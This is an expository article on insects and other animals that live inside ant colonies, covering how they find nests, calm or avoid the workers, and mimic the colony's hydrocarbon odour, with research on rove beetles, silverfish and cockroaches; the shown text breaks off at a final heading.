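# Social parasites and myrmecophiles: how outsiders live inside ant colonies

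## Ant colonies and the outsiders that live in them

The workers of an ant colony attack most animals that enter the nest, including ants of their own species from other nests. Even so, many species live in ant nests or under the care of ants, including beetles, mites, flies, caterpillars, aphids, fungi and other ants. An organism that lives with ants for at least part of its life is called a myrmecophile, or guest, and the colony or ant species it lives with is its host. Some guests are social parasites, which live off the labour and brood care of a whole colony rather than the body of one ant. Many social parasites are ants.

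Nobody has a complete list of myrmecophiles. The entomologist Erich Wasmann (1920) wrote in *Die Gastpflege der Ameisen* ("The care of guests by ants") that in 1894 he had counted 1,246 described species that regularly live with ants, and that the number had since more than doubled. Naragon, Viliunas and colleagues (2026), in *Symbiotic entrenchment through ecological Catch-22*, write that biologists suspect about 100,000 animal species live this way. For many of the beetles in that estimate, the only evidence is their body shape or where a collector found them.

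Counts of parasitic ants are firmer. Lenoir, D'Ettorre and colleagues (2001), in *Chemical Ecology and Social Parasitism in Ants*, gave about 220 described species out of more than 10,000 ant species. Rabeling, Casadei-Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Insights Into the Life History, Taxonomy, Host Use, and Biogeography*, gave about 400, from at least 91 separate evolutionary origins. The increase must come from better searching and classification, and it will probably continue. *Further records of social parasitic ants in Europe* reports that parasites make up 2.8% of the 14,190 known ant species, but a much higher proportion in Europe, where people have looked hardest.

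Many species live as guests in ant colonies, but individual guests are scarce. In the encyclopedia entry *Myrmecophiles*, James Danoff-Burg writes that there is often around one guest per 5,000 ants. The parasitic ant *Acromyrmex argentinus*, which Rabeling and colleagues studied in South America, occurs in roughly 1% of the colonies in a host population.

### The colony as one body

Biologists call an ant colony a superorganism because its members work and reproduce as parts of one unit, much as cells do in a body. In his 1910 lecture *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler meant the comparison literally. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities for feeding, producing offspring, and protecting itself and its offspring, and he argued that a colony meets this definition as well as any animal does. The queen, together with the winged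 males and young queens she produces, corresponds to the germ line, the cells from which the next generation comes. The workers, females that normally do not breed, correspond to the rest of the body. By Wheeler's figures, workers live three or four years at most, while the colony may last thirty or forty. Its members also fight off other colonies and as a rule do not merge with them, so the colony remains distinct.

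Ant larvae can develop into queens or workers, much as cells with the same genes can become skin or muscle. The food adult workers give a larva typically determines which it becomes (Matte and LeBoeuf, 2025, *Innovation in ant larval feeding*).

Outsiders can exploit this arrangement because workers spend their lives raising young that are not their own. These are normally the queen's young, so raising them spreads genes the workers share with her, but nothing guarantees that the young in the nest belong there. The queen can also be replaced. Wheeler described parasitic queens that enter a foreign nest, where the resident queen dies and the workers adopt the intruder. The queen and workers then belong to different species, and Wheeler described such a colony as having "the germ-plasm of one species and the soma of another".

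Rabeling and colleagues describe insect societies as dense concentrations of resources, which is why they attract so many parasites and predators. The workers carry in food and pass it around, and what they drop or discard piles up in refuse heaps. The eggs, larvae and pupae, which together make up the brood, are soft, immobile and nutritious. The nest is also good shelter. Wheeler noted that many species build mounds that serve as incubators, and that in the Alps and the Rocky Mountains the brood chambers face south or east to catch the sun. The workers can also protect an outsider from its enemies. The velvety tree ant of southern California, *Liometopum occidentale*, lives in colonies of about a million highly aggressive workers, which defend any insect that can live among them simply by keeping its enemies away.

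According to Danoff-Burg, a guest species typically keeps to one part of the colony, such as the refuse heaps, foraging columns, brood chambers or queen's chamber. Large, long-lived colonies hold more guest species, and more specialised ones, than small colonies do.

### How workers tell members from strangers

An ant's body, like that of many insects, has a thin coat of wax. Much of the wax consists of cuticular hydrocarbons, long chains of carbon and hydrogen that cells in the abdomen make and secrete onto the surface. In ants, the chains mostly have 23 to 32 carbon atoms. The coat keeps the ant from drying out, and ants also use it to recognize members of their colony. So an insect that changes or sheds its hydrocarbons to escape notice may also change how fast it loses water.

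Members of a colony share a blend of hydrocarbons, the colony odour. Each worker makes its own hydrocarbons, stores them in a gland beside the throat, and exchanges them with nestmates through food, grooming and contact. Lenoir and colleagues cite work on the desert ant *Cataglyphis niger* in which researchers tracked this exchange with radioactive compounds and found that individuals end up with a uniform odour. The blend differs between colonies and changes over time and with the seasons. Some ants exchange very little. *Pachycondyla apicalis*, for example, does not share liquid food and grooms little, and its workers may recognise one another individually.

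A worker checks another insect by touching it with the antennae and comparing its smell with a template, an internal representation of how a colony member should smell. If the difference exceeds a limit called the acceptance threshold, the worker rejects the insect and may attack it.

Ants learn the template, mostly in the first days of adult life. The best evidence comes from artificial colonies. When experimenters put together workers of two unrelated species, *Formica selysi* and *Manica rubida*, the ants took on some of each other's hydrocarbons and lived together without fighting. Ants can also tolerate strangers that smell different from them. In the "ant gardens" of tropical American forests, two species can share a nest and trails while each keeps its own hydrocarbon profile. Workers tolerate members of the other species from their own garden but attack those from elsewhere. Lenoir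 and colleagues infer that the ants have learned their neighbours' odour as well as their own.

Recognition also depends on age. A worker that has just emerged from the pupa carries only a small amount of hydrocarbons. In *Manica rubida*, a worker has about half as much five hours after emergence as two days later. Foreign colonies accept these young ants more readily than week-old workers. Outsiders can exploit recognition by odour by carrying little odour themselves or by smelling like the colony, which is called chemical mimicry.

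In 2001 Lenoir and colleagues still called the role of hydrocarbons debatable, though they cited direct evidence from *Cataglyphis niger* that hydrocarbons, and not the other fats on the cuticle, carry the signal. Twenty-five years later, Naragon and colleagues treat the matter as settled.

### Shared food and brood care

Many ants pass liquid food from mouth to mouth, a practice called trophallaxis. A forager fills its crop (a stomach-like storage pouch), returns to the nest and regurgitates drops to other workers, which pass them on. Larvae cannot walk to food, so in many species workers feed them the same way. Cassill and Tschinkel (1995), in *Allocation of liquid food to larvae via trophallaxis*, found that fire ant workers give a larva the same small portion at each regurgitation. A larva's total therefore depends on how often workers feed it, and an insect that could make them feed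 it more often would get more food.

Some guests get workers to feed them. Wasmann watched the rove beetle *Atemeles pratensoides* do this in Luxembourg in 1903. The beetle drums on an ant's head with its antennae, strokes the ant's cheeks with its raised forelegs and licks around the ant's mouth, as ants do when they ask for food. The ant then brings up a drop and the beetle drinks it. Another rove beetle, *Sceptobius lativentris*, takes food from the mouths of velvety tree ants and also eats their eggs and larvae.

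Guests exploit brood care in the same way. Danoff-Burg writes that the young of the more specialised guests eat regurgitated food that nurse ants would otherwise have given to the colony's own larvae. They also prey on those larvae, even with the nurses present. Nurses respond to odour, touch and secretions, with no separate check on what a larva will become, so they care for any insect that supplies the right signals.

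### Wasmann's classes of guest

Wasmann sorted solitary guests by their relations with the ants. He began with three classes in 1890, then added parasites in 1895 and livestock in 1902. Writers still use the scheme, with changes.

- Persecuted guests (synechthrans) live in or near the nest under attack. Most are predators of the ants or their brood, and many are rove beetles.
- Indifferently tolerated guests (synoeketes) get lodging but no care. They eat nest material and scraps, or steal brood and food. Wasmann thought that by far the most guests belonged here.
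- True guests (symphiles) get active care. The ants lick them for their secretions, feed many of them, and in some cases rear their larvae along with their own.
- Parasites in the narrow sense live on or in the body of an ant, its brood or another nest-dweller.
- Livestock (trophobionts) supply the ants with real food. The chief examples are aphids, whose sugary excretion, honeydew, the ants collect. Many of these animals live outside the nest, and the ants go to them.

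Wasmann said that intermediate cases link nearly all of these categories. A tolerated guest can become a persecuted one, since ants attack such guests when they are too obvious or bothersome. Danoff-Burg therefore also divides guests more coarsely into those that take part in the colony's social life and those that use the nest or the ants only as a place to live.

### Do ants have an instinct to foster guests?

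True guests puzzled Wasmann because some of them harm the colony that feeds them. The blood-red ant, *Formica sanguinea*, rears the larvae of the beetle *Lomechusa strumosa*, and in a heavily affected colony the ants care for their own brood less and less well until the colony dies out. Wasmann proposed that certain ants have inherited "symphily instincts", offshoots of the brood-care instinct directed at particular guest species. He added that the ants had bred these guests over many generations by tending the ones that pleased them most, much as people breed animals.

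His main evidence was an experiment from 1889. He raised a colony of *F. sanguinea* from newly emerged workers that had never met a *Lomechusa*, and they immediately treated the beetles as if they already knew them. In the same nest he let a few workers of another species, *F. rufibarbis*, hatch from cocoons. These workers attacked the beetles at first, even though the beetles had the same colony odour as the other ants in the nest. In independent colonies of *F. rufibarbis* and the related *F. fusca*, workers attacked the beetle, licked it only after some experience, and ate its larvae.

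Wheeler rejected the whole idea in 1918. According to Wasmann, who quotes him at length, Wheeler held that differences in how ants treated guests were slight adjustments that individual ants made during their lifetimes. Ant larvae secrete saliva and other fluids that their nurses lick up, so nursing is already an exchange of food. Ants that lick and feed a beetle are doing essentially the same thing, so no second instinct is needed to explain it. Wheeler had coined the word trophallaxis for this exchange, in a broader sense than it has today. He also mocked the logic by comparing it to a doctor's explanation of why three maiden aunts keep cats, parrots and monkeys. A doctor who attributes a cat-loving, a parrot-loving and a monkey-loving instinct to them has only given Greek names to what they do.

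Wasmann replied that the comparison would work if the aunts belonged to three different species and their tastes were inherited. He had the stronger argument on that narrow point. If his observations are right, inexperienced workers of two species responded differently to the same beetle in the same nest, which individual learning does not explain.

But an inherited difference in response doesn't show that ants have an instinct for tending guests, because the beetle's secretions may simply trigger brood care more strongly in one ant species than in another. Wasmann's explanation also requires selection or some other process to have built up a tendency that can destroy the colony. He could account for this only through the inheritance of acquired characters, and suggested that stimulants in the beetles' secretions reached the germ cells of the breeding ants through their food. Biologists have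 since abandoned that kind of explanation. Danoff-Burg describes guest secretions as triggers for behaviour that resembles the ants' normal brood care, which is much closer to Wheeler's view.

### Parasites, commensals and mutualists

Wasmann's classes mostly describe how the ants treat the guest. Parmentier (2016) gives the usual terms for how the guest affects the ants. In mutualism both partners benefit, in parasitism one benefits at the other's expense, and in commensalism one benefits while the other is unaffected. Ants can treat a harmful guest well. *Lomechusa*, for example, receives the best treatment of any guest in the nest and may do the most damage.

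Wasmann and Wheeler agreed on little else about this subject, but both called the relation between ants and true guests mutualistic, reasoning that the guests provide secretions in return for their keep. Their contemporary Karl Escherich called it a social disease. If we judge the relation by its effect on the colony, Escherich had the stronger case wherever the guest eats brood. Wasmann himself conceded that most of these secretions please the ants without feeding them, so a worker's eagerness to lick a beetle is no evidence that the colony benefits.

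It can be hard to measure how an outsider affects its host colony. Brassard and Kwapich (2026), in *Novel Worker-Like Behavior Observed in Gynes of the Social Parasite Tetramorium microgyna*, saw about ten young queens of a parasitic ant in South Africa carrying soil out of the nest alongside their hosts. They argue that this apparent help would count as mutualism only if the hosts gained more from the digging than they lost by rearing the queens, and they doubt that so few queens made much difference.

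The class can also change with conditions. Ants that collect honeydew from aphids may eat some of the aphids when there are many. A scavenger that does no harm to a large, well-fed colony might take food that a small, hungry one needs. Danoff-Burg suggests that some highly adapted guests benefit their hosts during one part of the life cycle, whatever their effect during the rest of it. It is therefore safer to apply "parasite" or "mutualist" to a relationship at a given time and place than to a species.

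### What an outsider has to manage

An outsider first has to find a nest and get past the workers. On the way in or once inside, it must pass for a member of the colony or at least avoid being treated as an enemy. Then it must eat, from the stores, from the brood or from the mouths of the workers, and it must reproduce, which for many parasitic ants means replacing the host queen or living beside her. Aphids, some caterpillars and the fungi that leafcutter ants grow instead supply the ants with food, which gives the ants a reason to keep them. Any of these guests must stay tolerated for as long as it lives there, even as the harm it does to the colony adds up. Over many generations, its lineage may also lose the ability to live anywhere else.

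## Finding the nest and getting past the workers

Ants coordinate much of what they do with pheromones, chemicals that one animal releases and others of its species respond to. A forager that finds food marks a trail, and a disturbed worker alerts its nestmates with an alarm pheromone. Some other animals also smell these signals and use them to find ants, which biologists call eavesdropping. *Interspecific Eavesdropping on Ant Chemical Communication* (2020), a review, reports that at least 25 families of insects, spiders and their relatives may do this.

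Some pheromone trails last several days and lead to the nest or food. Alarm pheromones evaporate quickly, so they reveal the ants' location only briefly, but they spread through the air. That may be why most suspected eavesdroppers on alarm pheromones are flying insects.

Researchers have tested how a few species use chemical cues to find ants or their nests. The beetle *Paussus favieri*, which eats ants and their brood inside the nest, followed trails of the ant *Pheidole pallidula* in laboratory experiments with extracts of the ants' glands. The spider *Habronestes bradleyi* finds its prey, the ant *Iridomyrmex purpureus*, by detecting 6-methyl-5-hepten-2-one, a compound that injured or agitated workers release. The hoverfly *Microdon mutabilis* lays its eggs at nests of *Formica lemani*, where its larvae eat the brood. A female extends her egg-laying tube when she smells a colony, and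 experimenters traced this response to one compound from the ants' heads. This response shows that she can recognise a host nest, but not from how far away.

The chemistry of trail-following is less certain. Cockroaches, crickets, caterpillars and many beetles follow ant trails, and some guests of army ants are more sensitive to the trail pheromone than the ants are. But experimenters had used whole gland extracts, and the review found no study that tested an individual trail compound. The only compounds identified were alarm or defence substances.

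One of the better field tests also involves an alarm compound. In *Dead ant walking*, Mathis and Tsutsui (2016) worked on a Mexican coffee plantation, studying the rove beetle *Myrmedonota xipe*, which preys on the aggressive tree ant *Azteca sericeasur*. They set open vials beside nest trees at 20 sites and watched each for 15 minutes. Vials of 2-heptanone, the main compound in the ants' alarm pheromone, attracted more beetles than vials of plain solvent. A second compound from the pheromone did not attract them.

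These beetles avoid most of the danger by choosing ants that fight badly. Parasitic flies find *Azteca* workers by the same pheromone and lay eggs in them. In a laboratory arena, parasitised workers attacked the beetles less than healthy ones did. Mathis and Tsutsui then put single ants in 624 traps around the plantation. After two days, beetles had eaten 14.7% of the ants parasitised by the larger of two fly species, 2.5% of those parasitised by the smaller, and none of the healthy ants. They ate none of the ants pricked with a pin, so a wound alone does not attract the beetles. This way of hunting depends on flies having attacked first, and it feeds the beetle without bringing it closer to the brood.

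### How *Lomechusoides* gets carried to the brood

Some guests get the workers to carry them in. The best-studied is the beetle *Lomechusoides strumosus*, which lives with the blood-red ant. Wasmann called it *Lomechusa strumosa*, but *Lomechusa* is now the name for the beetles he called *Atemeles*. Hölldobler, Kwapich and Haight (2018), in *Behavior and exocrine glands in the myrmecophilous beetle Lomechusoides strumosus*, combined experiments from the late 1960s with a new study of the beetle's glands. They placed beetles outside laboratory nests and observed them.

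A worker that meets the beetle is often somewhat aggressive at first. The beetle holds its large thighs out almost horizontally and turns so that an ant coming from the side reaches a leg first. The thighs have tufts of hair and closely packed gland cells, and the ant usually begins to lick them. Hölldobler and colleagues think this delays the ant on its way to the more important glands on the abdomen.

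While the ant licks, the beetle bends backwards to touch the ant with the tips of its antennae, which are packed with chemical sensors. It often curls up its abdomen and points the tip at the ant, which licks it too. A white droplet often appears there, probably from the hindgut, and sometimes a clearer fluid seeps from a pair of glands at the sides. The researchers call these sources, together with other gland tissue near the tip, the appeasement glands, because the ants' aggression fades during this stage.

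After 5 to 20 minutes the beetle lets the ants reach the tufts of golden hair along the sides of its abdomen. Gland cells open among these hairs. An ant grips a tuft and lifts the beetle, which folds its legs and antennae tightly against its body, in the posture of a pupa. The ant carries it into the nest, where it ends up in the brood chamber. Hölldobler and colleagues therefore call the glands under the tufts adoption glands. Some beetles skip the earlier steps and walk into the nest on their own, where a worker may pick them up.

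To measure the first stage, the researchers put newly collected beetles in jars with ten unfamiliar workers each and recorded every contact for 15 minutes. The ants touched the tip of the abdomen most and the legs second, which fits the proposed sequence but doesn't isolate the effect of any one secretion. The researchers infer that the adoption glands imitate the pheromone that makes workers tend larvae, and that they stimulate workers more strongly than a larva can. This is plausible because the ants carry the beetle, which takes a pupa-like posture, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not identify the compound.

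The beetle also has a gland in its back that releases noxious chemicals called benzoquinones. It discharged this gland at other ant species but hardly ever at its host ants.

To get in this way, the beetle needs a large set of glands and has to spend several minutes within reach of the workers' jaws. It has to do this more than once because, according to Wasmann's observations, adults leave the nest where they grew up, mate in another colony, and may then move to a third before their larvae appear. Workers that accept the adults still usually throw out any pupae they find hidden in the nest's soil.

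### Food from the workers

In the brood chamber the beetle eats the ants' young and also gets food by trophallaxis. It reaches for a worker's labium, or lower lip, and the worker usually regurgitates. Unlike the *Atemeles* beetle that Wasmann watched in Luxembourg, it doesn't stroke the ant with its forelegs. Workers often keep their mandibles closed while they feed it, much as they do with a larva, but at other times they open them wide, as they do with an adult nestmate.

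Wasmann had demonstrated the transfer by dyeing the ants' food and dissecting the beetles. Hölldobler and colleagues measured it by feeding ants honey water that contained radioactive phosphorus. They put two beetles with each group of ten fed ants and measured the radioactivity of the living insects a day later. In the 19 groups whose ants came from a nest where the beetles had already lived for at least a week, the beetles held about as much of the food as the ants did. In the 13 groups whose ants came from other colonies, the beetles held only about 10% as much.

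So a beetle can get some food from unfamiliar ants, but it needs time with a colony to get a full share. The researchers suggest that it picks up the colony odour through close contact during adoption, which would explain the difference, but they did not measure the beetles' odour. They also suggest that adult beetles may receive more food than worker ants, as they had found in the related *Lomechusa pubicollis*. Their measurements in this study don't support this, since even the familiar beetles received only as much as the ants.

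The beetles pass hardly any food to the ants. When beetles full of labelled food spent 48 hours with unfed ants, only about 4% of it reached the ants. The ants probably got it from the white droplet from the beetles' abdomens, because the droplet also contained the label. The droplet may also calm workers.

### Which older claims survived

The tracer experiments confirmed Wasmann's claim that workers feed the beetle, but other parts of his account have less support. He suspected that females bear live young, because he found tiny larvae on the ants' egg piles but never any beetle eggs. Hölldobler and colleagues found no anatomical sign of live birth and suggest that the eggs may look like ant eggs. They also found no evidence for the autumn moves between nests that he described, and they side with his critics on the ants' supposed instinct for fostering guests.

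They also checked Karl Jordan's 1913 description of the beetle's glands. Contrary to Wasmann, Jordan correctly said that the golden hairs have nerves and sit among glands. He was also right that the large gland in the back is for defence, but he misdescribed the cells beneath the hairs and missed the paired glands near the tip of the abdomen.

The most important revision is that the beetle raises its abdomen mostly to present its appeasement glands. Earlier observers, including Wasmann and Jordan, thought the beetle was spraying its repellent. But the repellent has a strong smell, and Hölldobler and colleagues hardly ever noticed it when beetles met host ants. Instead, they saw the ants licking the tip of the raised abdomen.

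### Calming workers from a distance

A secretion that calms ants doesn't always get a beetle to the brood. *Platyusa sonomae* is a rove beetle that lives with the velvety tree ant and hunts its workers, biting through their narrow waists. It smells roughly like its host, but workers still sometimes recognise it as a stranger. When a worker approaches with its mandibles spread, the beetle presents the tip of its abdomen, and an unidentified substance from a gland there calms the ant (Naragon 2025, *Cuticular Hydrocarbons in Myrmecophiles are a Mechanism of Symbiotic Entrenchment*).

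*Platyusa* also has a benzoquinone gland, which it uses against other ant species but not against its host, even while a host ant is biting it. It may hold back because benzoquinones could make the attack worse. In related beetles, researchers have suggested that these chemicals provoke ants while another compound in the gland, sulcatone, drives them away. Sulcatone is another name for the compound that leads *Habronestes* spiders to their prey, and Naragon identified it as the main alarm pheromone of the velvety tree ant. *Platyusa* has a little sulcatone in its defensive gland, which might keep a crowd of ants from gathering if the beetle sprayed. Nobody has tested this in *Platyusa*.

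*Platyusa* mostly keeps away from workers. Naragon and colleagues tracked beetles and ants together in small arenas for 24 hours, and *Platyusa* spent less than 5% of the time touching ants, about as little as a free-living rove beetle. *Sceptobius lativentris*, which lives with the same ant and takes food from workers' mouths, spent more than 30%. *Platyusa* lives in the leaf litter around nest trees and along foraging trails, and Naragon never found it inside the trees. Its secretion lets it survive a brief encounter with a worker, but it goes without the brood and the workers' regurgitated food.

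A third beetle with the same host, *Liometoxenus newtonarum*, may subdue ants without offering them anything to lick. In the laboratory, Naragon saw the beetle apparently release the contents of its abdominal gland near workers, which then moved less and became less aggressive. The gland contains mostly esters, with only a little of the benzoquinones that dominate the glands of many related beetles. A gland that once served for defense may now produce a sedative, but the evidence so far is only observation. The beetle also smells much like the ants, which alone might explain why workers from its own colony never attacked it. Exposing ants to the secretion without the beetle would help distinguish these explanations.

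It is also unclear how far into the nest *Liometoxenus* gets, and the evidence so far that it reaches the brood is weak. Naragon collected it from nest openings and believed that it could reach the whole nest, though he had not confirmed that it ate brood. Naragon and colleagues later described it as living mainly at entrances and on trails, where it eats adult workers. Bittel (2026), in *Beetles steal the scent of ants to secretly live among them*, also describes it as living outside the colony and preying on adult ants there.

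### Armour, stillness and speed

Some guests don't need to calm the workers because they can withstand or avoid an attack. Many have a shell too hard for ant bites to do much damage, and some small rove beetles can also fold themselves into a ball. Armour protects a guest even after workers have recognised it as an intruder, so it has less need to match the colony odour closely. But a hard shell doesn't prompt workers to feed the guest or carry it to the brood, so an armoured guest has to find its own food.

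Keeping still can also work, at least at the edge of the nest. The darkling beetle *Anchomma costatum* lives in the leaf litter and refuse piles of velvety tree ants. It freezes whenever an ant is near, and Naragon found that workers seemed not to notice it even when they touched it. The beetle also carries hydrocarbons like those of the ants, so stillness may be only part of why they don't notice it. It can't feed while it is frozen, and nobody has seen it interact with the ants in any other way.

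Crickets of the genus *Myrmecophilus* are more active and take more risks. The Californian species that lives with velvety tree ants can be numerous in their nests, and workers usually ignore it. But Naragon saw workers attack these crickets occasionally and found some with missing limbs. Such injuries reflect only the attacks that crickets survived, so they understate how often crickets fail to escape. Other species in the genus take food from ants' mouths, though they approach cautiously because the ants are hostile.

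## Smelling like a member of the colony

A guest can survive a brief encounter with workers by calming them or by freezing when they approach. But if it lives among them, they inspect it with their antennae many times a day, so it helps to smell like the colony. Some guests make the right cuticular hydrocarbons themselves, which biologists call innate chemical mimicry. Others take them from the ants or from nest material, which is called acquired chemical mimicry. A guest can also do both.

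A guest that makes its own odour already has it when it first meets an ant, and keeps it while away from the nest. But it is unlikely to match a colony's odour closely, because that odour differs between nests and changes over time. A worker's odour is also a complex blend. Von Beeren, Schulz and colleagues (2011) point out in *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies* that an insect only distantly related to ants would have to evolve the ability to make many compounds in the right proportions. Ant larvae are easier to imitate, as some caterpillars do, because their odour is simpler and probably varies less between colonies.

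Compounds that a guest takes from the ants match the colony's scent exactly because they are the colony's own. They stay current as long as the guest keeps collecting them, but wear off if it stops. To get its first supply, the guest has to touch ants before it smells like them.

A third option is to carry too little scent for workers to notice, which biologists call chemical insignificance. Newly emerged workers survive in foreign colonies this way, but a thin coat of hydrocarbons gives less protection against drying out.

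### Three beetles with one host

The most detailed evidence on how ant guests produce their hosts' odour or acquire it from them comes from the three rove beetles that live with the velvety tree ant. Naragon and colleagues washed the hydrocarbons off beetles and ants with a solvent and identified them by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. All three beetles carry nearly every compound found on the ants. Their last common ancestor lived about 89 million years ago and was probably free-living, which suggests that they did not inherit this resemblance from it.

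Some of the beetles match the ants more closely than others. The researchers compared the compounds on each beetle, and their proportions, with those of the average worker from its nest. *Sceptobius*, which lives deepest in the nest, was the closest match, no further from that average than individual workers were. *Liometoxenus* has a few compounds that the ants lack. *Platyusa* also has extra compounds, and it carries some of the shared ones in different proportions. It was the poorest match of the three, though still closer to the ants than four free-living rove beetles were.

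The researchers measured carbon isotopes to find out where the compounds came from. Carbon has a common light form, carbon-12, and a rarer heavy form, carbon-13, and their ratio in an animal's body depends partly on its diet. If a beetle and an ant each make the same hydrocarbon, its ratio will often differ between them, but it will be the same if the compound on both animals comes from one source.

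A single beetle carries too little material for this test, so the researchers compared four pools of 20 *Platyusa* with ants from the same colony as each pool. They got clear readings for three hydrocarbons. For each one, the beetles' value differed from the ants' by about 5 per mille (parts per thousand), which means *Platyusa* makes these compounds itself. Two other results support this. *Platyusa* that lived without ants on a diet of dead fruit flies kept nearly the same blend, and the amount of hydrocarbons on the beetles fell when the researchers blocked CYP4G, the gene for the last step in making them.

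In *Sceptobius*, all five hydrocarbons that could be measured had carbon isotope ratios that overlapped with those of the ants. This suggests a common source, probably the ants, since workers outnumber the beetles by a hundred or a thousand to one. But a match is weaker evidence than a difference, because *Sceptobius* eats food that ants regurgitate, and any hydrocarbons it made itself might have a similar ratio.

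In a labelling experiment, researchers coated ants with hydrocarbons that contained deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and put each ant in a small dark arena with one beetle for 24 hours. *Sceptobius* picked up a measurable amount of the label, while *Platyusa* and the free-living rove beetle *Dalotia* picked up almost none. This fits the tracking data, in which *Sceptobius* spent far more time touching ants than the other two beetles did.

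*Sceptobius* spends much of that time grooming the ant. It climbs onto the ant's back and holds the bases of its antennae in its mandibles. Then it repeatedly scrapes its feet over the ant and its own body. Its feet have dense hairs that related free-living beetles lack, and these probably help it pick up the ant's hydrocarbons.

*Liometoxenus* may both take compounds from the ants and make its own. It crawls under workers and rubs its back against them, which could transfer their hydrocarbons, but it must make at least the compounds that the ants lack. The isotope and labelling tests did not include this beetle, so the share of its compounds that comes from the ants is unknown.

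### How *Sceptobius* stops making its own odour

Although adult *Sceptobius* get their hydrocarbons from ants, the species still has a complete set of genes for making them, which it needs early in life. Females lay their eggs in damp soil at the nest entrance, where the larvae develop without feeding and then pupate. Larvae, pupae and newly emerged adults all make hydrocarbons, which probably protect them from drying out. A new adult has only 31 compounds on its body, while a beetle that has joined the colony has 73, with about ten times the total mass. The new adult has to find an ant to groom, and the nearest one probably belongs to the colony its mother lived in.

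If the beetle kept making its own compounds, they would spoil its match with the ants. Naragon and colleagues calculated the blends that would result from adding the average coat of a new adult to the coats of beetles from inside the colony. Most fell outside the range found on ants.

The beetle avoids this by stopping production. CYP4G activity peaks when the adult emerges, falls to about 30% of that peak within three days, and is barely detectable in beetles that have joined a colony. Genes for earlier steps in production decline in the same way. These measurements used only three or four beetles for each age, but two different methods gave the same pattern. The shutdown appears to be permanent. Adults separated from ants don't resume production, and they soon die.

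To test how ants treat a beetle with the wrong odour, the researchers used a mistake *Sceptobius* makes. It recognises its host ants by their hydrocarbons, and *Platyusa* smells enough like an ant that *Sceptobius* will groom it too. The researchers kept *Sceptobius* for two hours in small vials with seven or eight *Platyusa*, enough to cover the floor and ensure contact even without grooming. Control beetles spent the same time in empty vials. Each beetle then spent five minutes with three workers from its own colony while a camera recorded bites, threats with open mandibles and neutral contacts.

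The beetles that had been with *Platyusa* no longer matched the ants, and workers attacked them repeatedly. The beetles' blends had shifted about as far as the calculation predicted for a beetle that kept making its own compounds.

This is good evidence that *Sceptobius* depends on its odour to stay safe, because workers from its own colony became aggressive towards it after it spent two hours with *Platyusa*. It is less direct evidence that the shutdown is necessary. Other substances from *Platyusa*, such as gland secretions, may have rubbed off along with the hydrocarbons, and the controls don't rule this out because they had no companions. Coating beetles with the hydrocarbons of newly emerged *Sceptobius* would test more directly whether the shutdown is necessary.

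Nobody has tested whether *Platyusa* benefits from its rougher match to the ants' scent. Because it can avoid workers or calm them, it may need the resemblance only for the first moment of contact, or hardly at all.

### Silverfish separated from their hosts

Fifteen years earlier, von Beeren and colleagues had used a labelled compound to show that a guest can take hydrocarbons from its host. They studied *Malayatelura ponerophila*, a silverfish that steals food from the ant *Leptogenys distinguenda* in Malaysia. These ants hunt in raiding columns and move their nests, and the silverfish moves with them. Inside the nest it rubs against workers, mostly newly emerged ones, which move less and are less aggressive than older workers.

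The researchers coated 60 newly emerged workers with a labelled hydrocarbon and kept them for three days with 100 older workers, 21 silverfish and 10 woodlice. The woodlice, which the ants ignore, served as a control for compounds spreading through the nest by accident. By the end, the silverfish carried about 45 nanograms of the label per square millimetre of body surface, almost as much as the coated ants. Older workers carried about 11, and the typical woodlouse carried none. The label stuck to other woodlice when the researchers coated them directly, so the control woodlice had stayed free of it because they had little contact with the ants.

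The second experiment tested whether the odour silverfish take from the ants protects them. The researchers kept silverfish away from ants for six or nine days, then put them, one at a time, in a nest of 200 workers from their home colony. They recorded each silverfish's first 50 encounters and compared them with those of silverfish that had stayed with the ants.

Isolation reduced the silverfish's hydrocarbons from about 55 nanograms per square millimetre to between 11 and 14, and the remaining blend was less like that of the ants. Workers seized 4% of the silverfish that had stayed with the colony, 26% of those isolated for six days and 20% of those isolated for nine. The seizures alone would be weak evidence, because the 26% comes mostly from one colony, where workers seized all eight isolated silverfish. But workers in all four colonies were more aggressive to the isolated animals, which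 is more convincing.

To check whether isolation had weakened the silverfish or given them a foreign smell, the researchers isolated some for six days and then let them spend 24 hours with 50 newly emerged ants. These silverfish smelled more like the colony than those tested straight after isolation, and workers attacked them less. Ants make their own hydrocarbons, so workers were aggressive in only 5 of 2,777 encounters with ants that had been isolated for nine days.

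A silverfish needs to touch ants to renew its odour, but the longer it goes without contact, the weaker its odour gets and the more dangerous it is to touch them. Being quick and hard to grip gives it some chance of regaining contact. About three quarters of the isolated silverfish survived the trials, though the researchers took seized animals away before the ants could kill them.

### Cockroaches in leafcutter nests

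A guest can smell like one particular colony even when nobody knows how. Cockroaches of the genus *Attaphila*, about 3 millimetres long, live with leafcutter ants and apparently eat the fungus that the ants grow. They travel to other nests along foraging trails or by clinging to young queens that are leaving to mate. In *Chemical disguise of myrmecophilous cockroaches and its implications for understanding nestmate recognition*, Nehring, Dani and colleagues (2016) tested 45 cockroaches from nests of *Atta colombica* and 25 from nests of *Acromyrmex octospinosus* in Panama. Each host species had a different cockroach species, neither of which had a scientific name.

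The researchers put each cockroach in a dish with a piece of fungus and a few workers from its own colony, another colony of the same ant species, or the other ant species. Workers from the cockroach's own colony hardly ever attacked. Those from another colony of the same species did, and those of the other species attacked most. After 48 hours, 17 of 22 cockroaches were alive among workers from their own colony, compared with 9 of 23 among workers from another colony of the same species and 10 of 25 among workers of the other species. The researchers estimated that about a third of the cockroaches would have died in the dishes even without being attacked.

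The chemistry fits this behaviour more clearly for *Atta* than for *Acromyrmex*. A statistical procedure that sorted ants and cockroaches by colony placed 34 of 39 animals from *Atta* nests correctly, including 18 of 20 cockroaches. It placed 22 of 27 animals from *Acromyrmex* nests correctly, including all 15 ants but only 7 of 12 cockroaches. Random groupings gave about 48% correct in the *Acromyrmex* sample. The colony odour of the *Acromyrmex* cockroaches may therefore be weak, or it may depend on compounds that the analysis missed. Leafcutter ants probably also use volatile substances to recognise one another.

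Nehring and colleagues could not tell whether the cockroaches make their odour or take it from the ants. An odour specific to one colony suggests that they take at least part of it, because a blend that varies from nest to nest would be hard to make. Moving cockroaches to a colony of the other host, or isolating them as von Beeren's group did with silverfish, would help settle the question.

### Too little scent to notice

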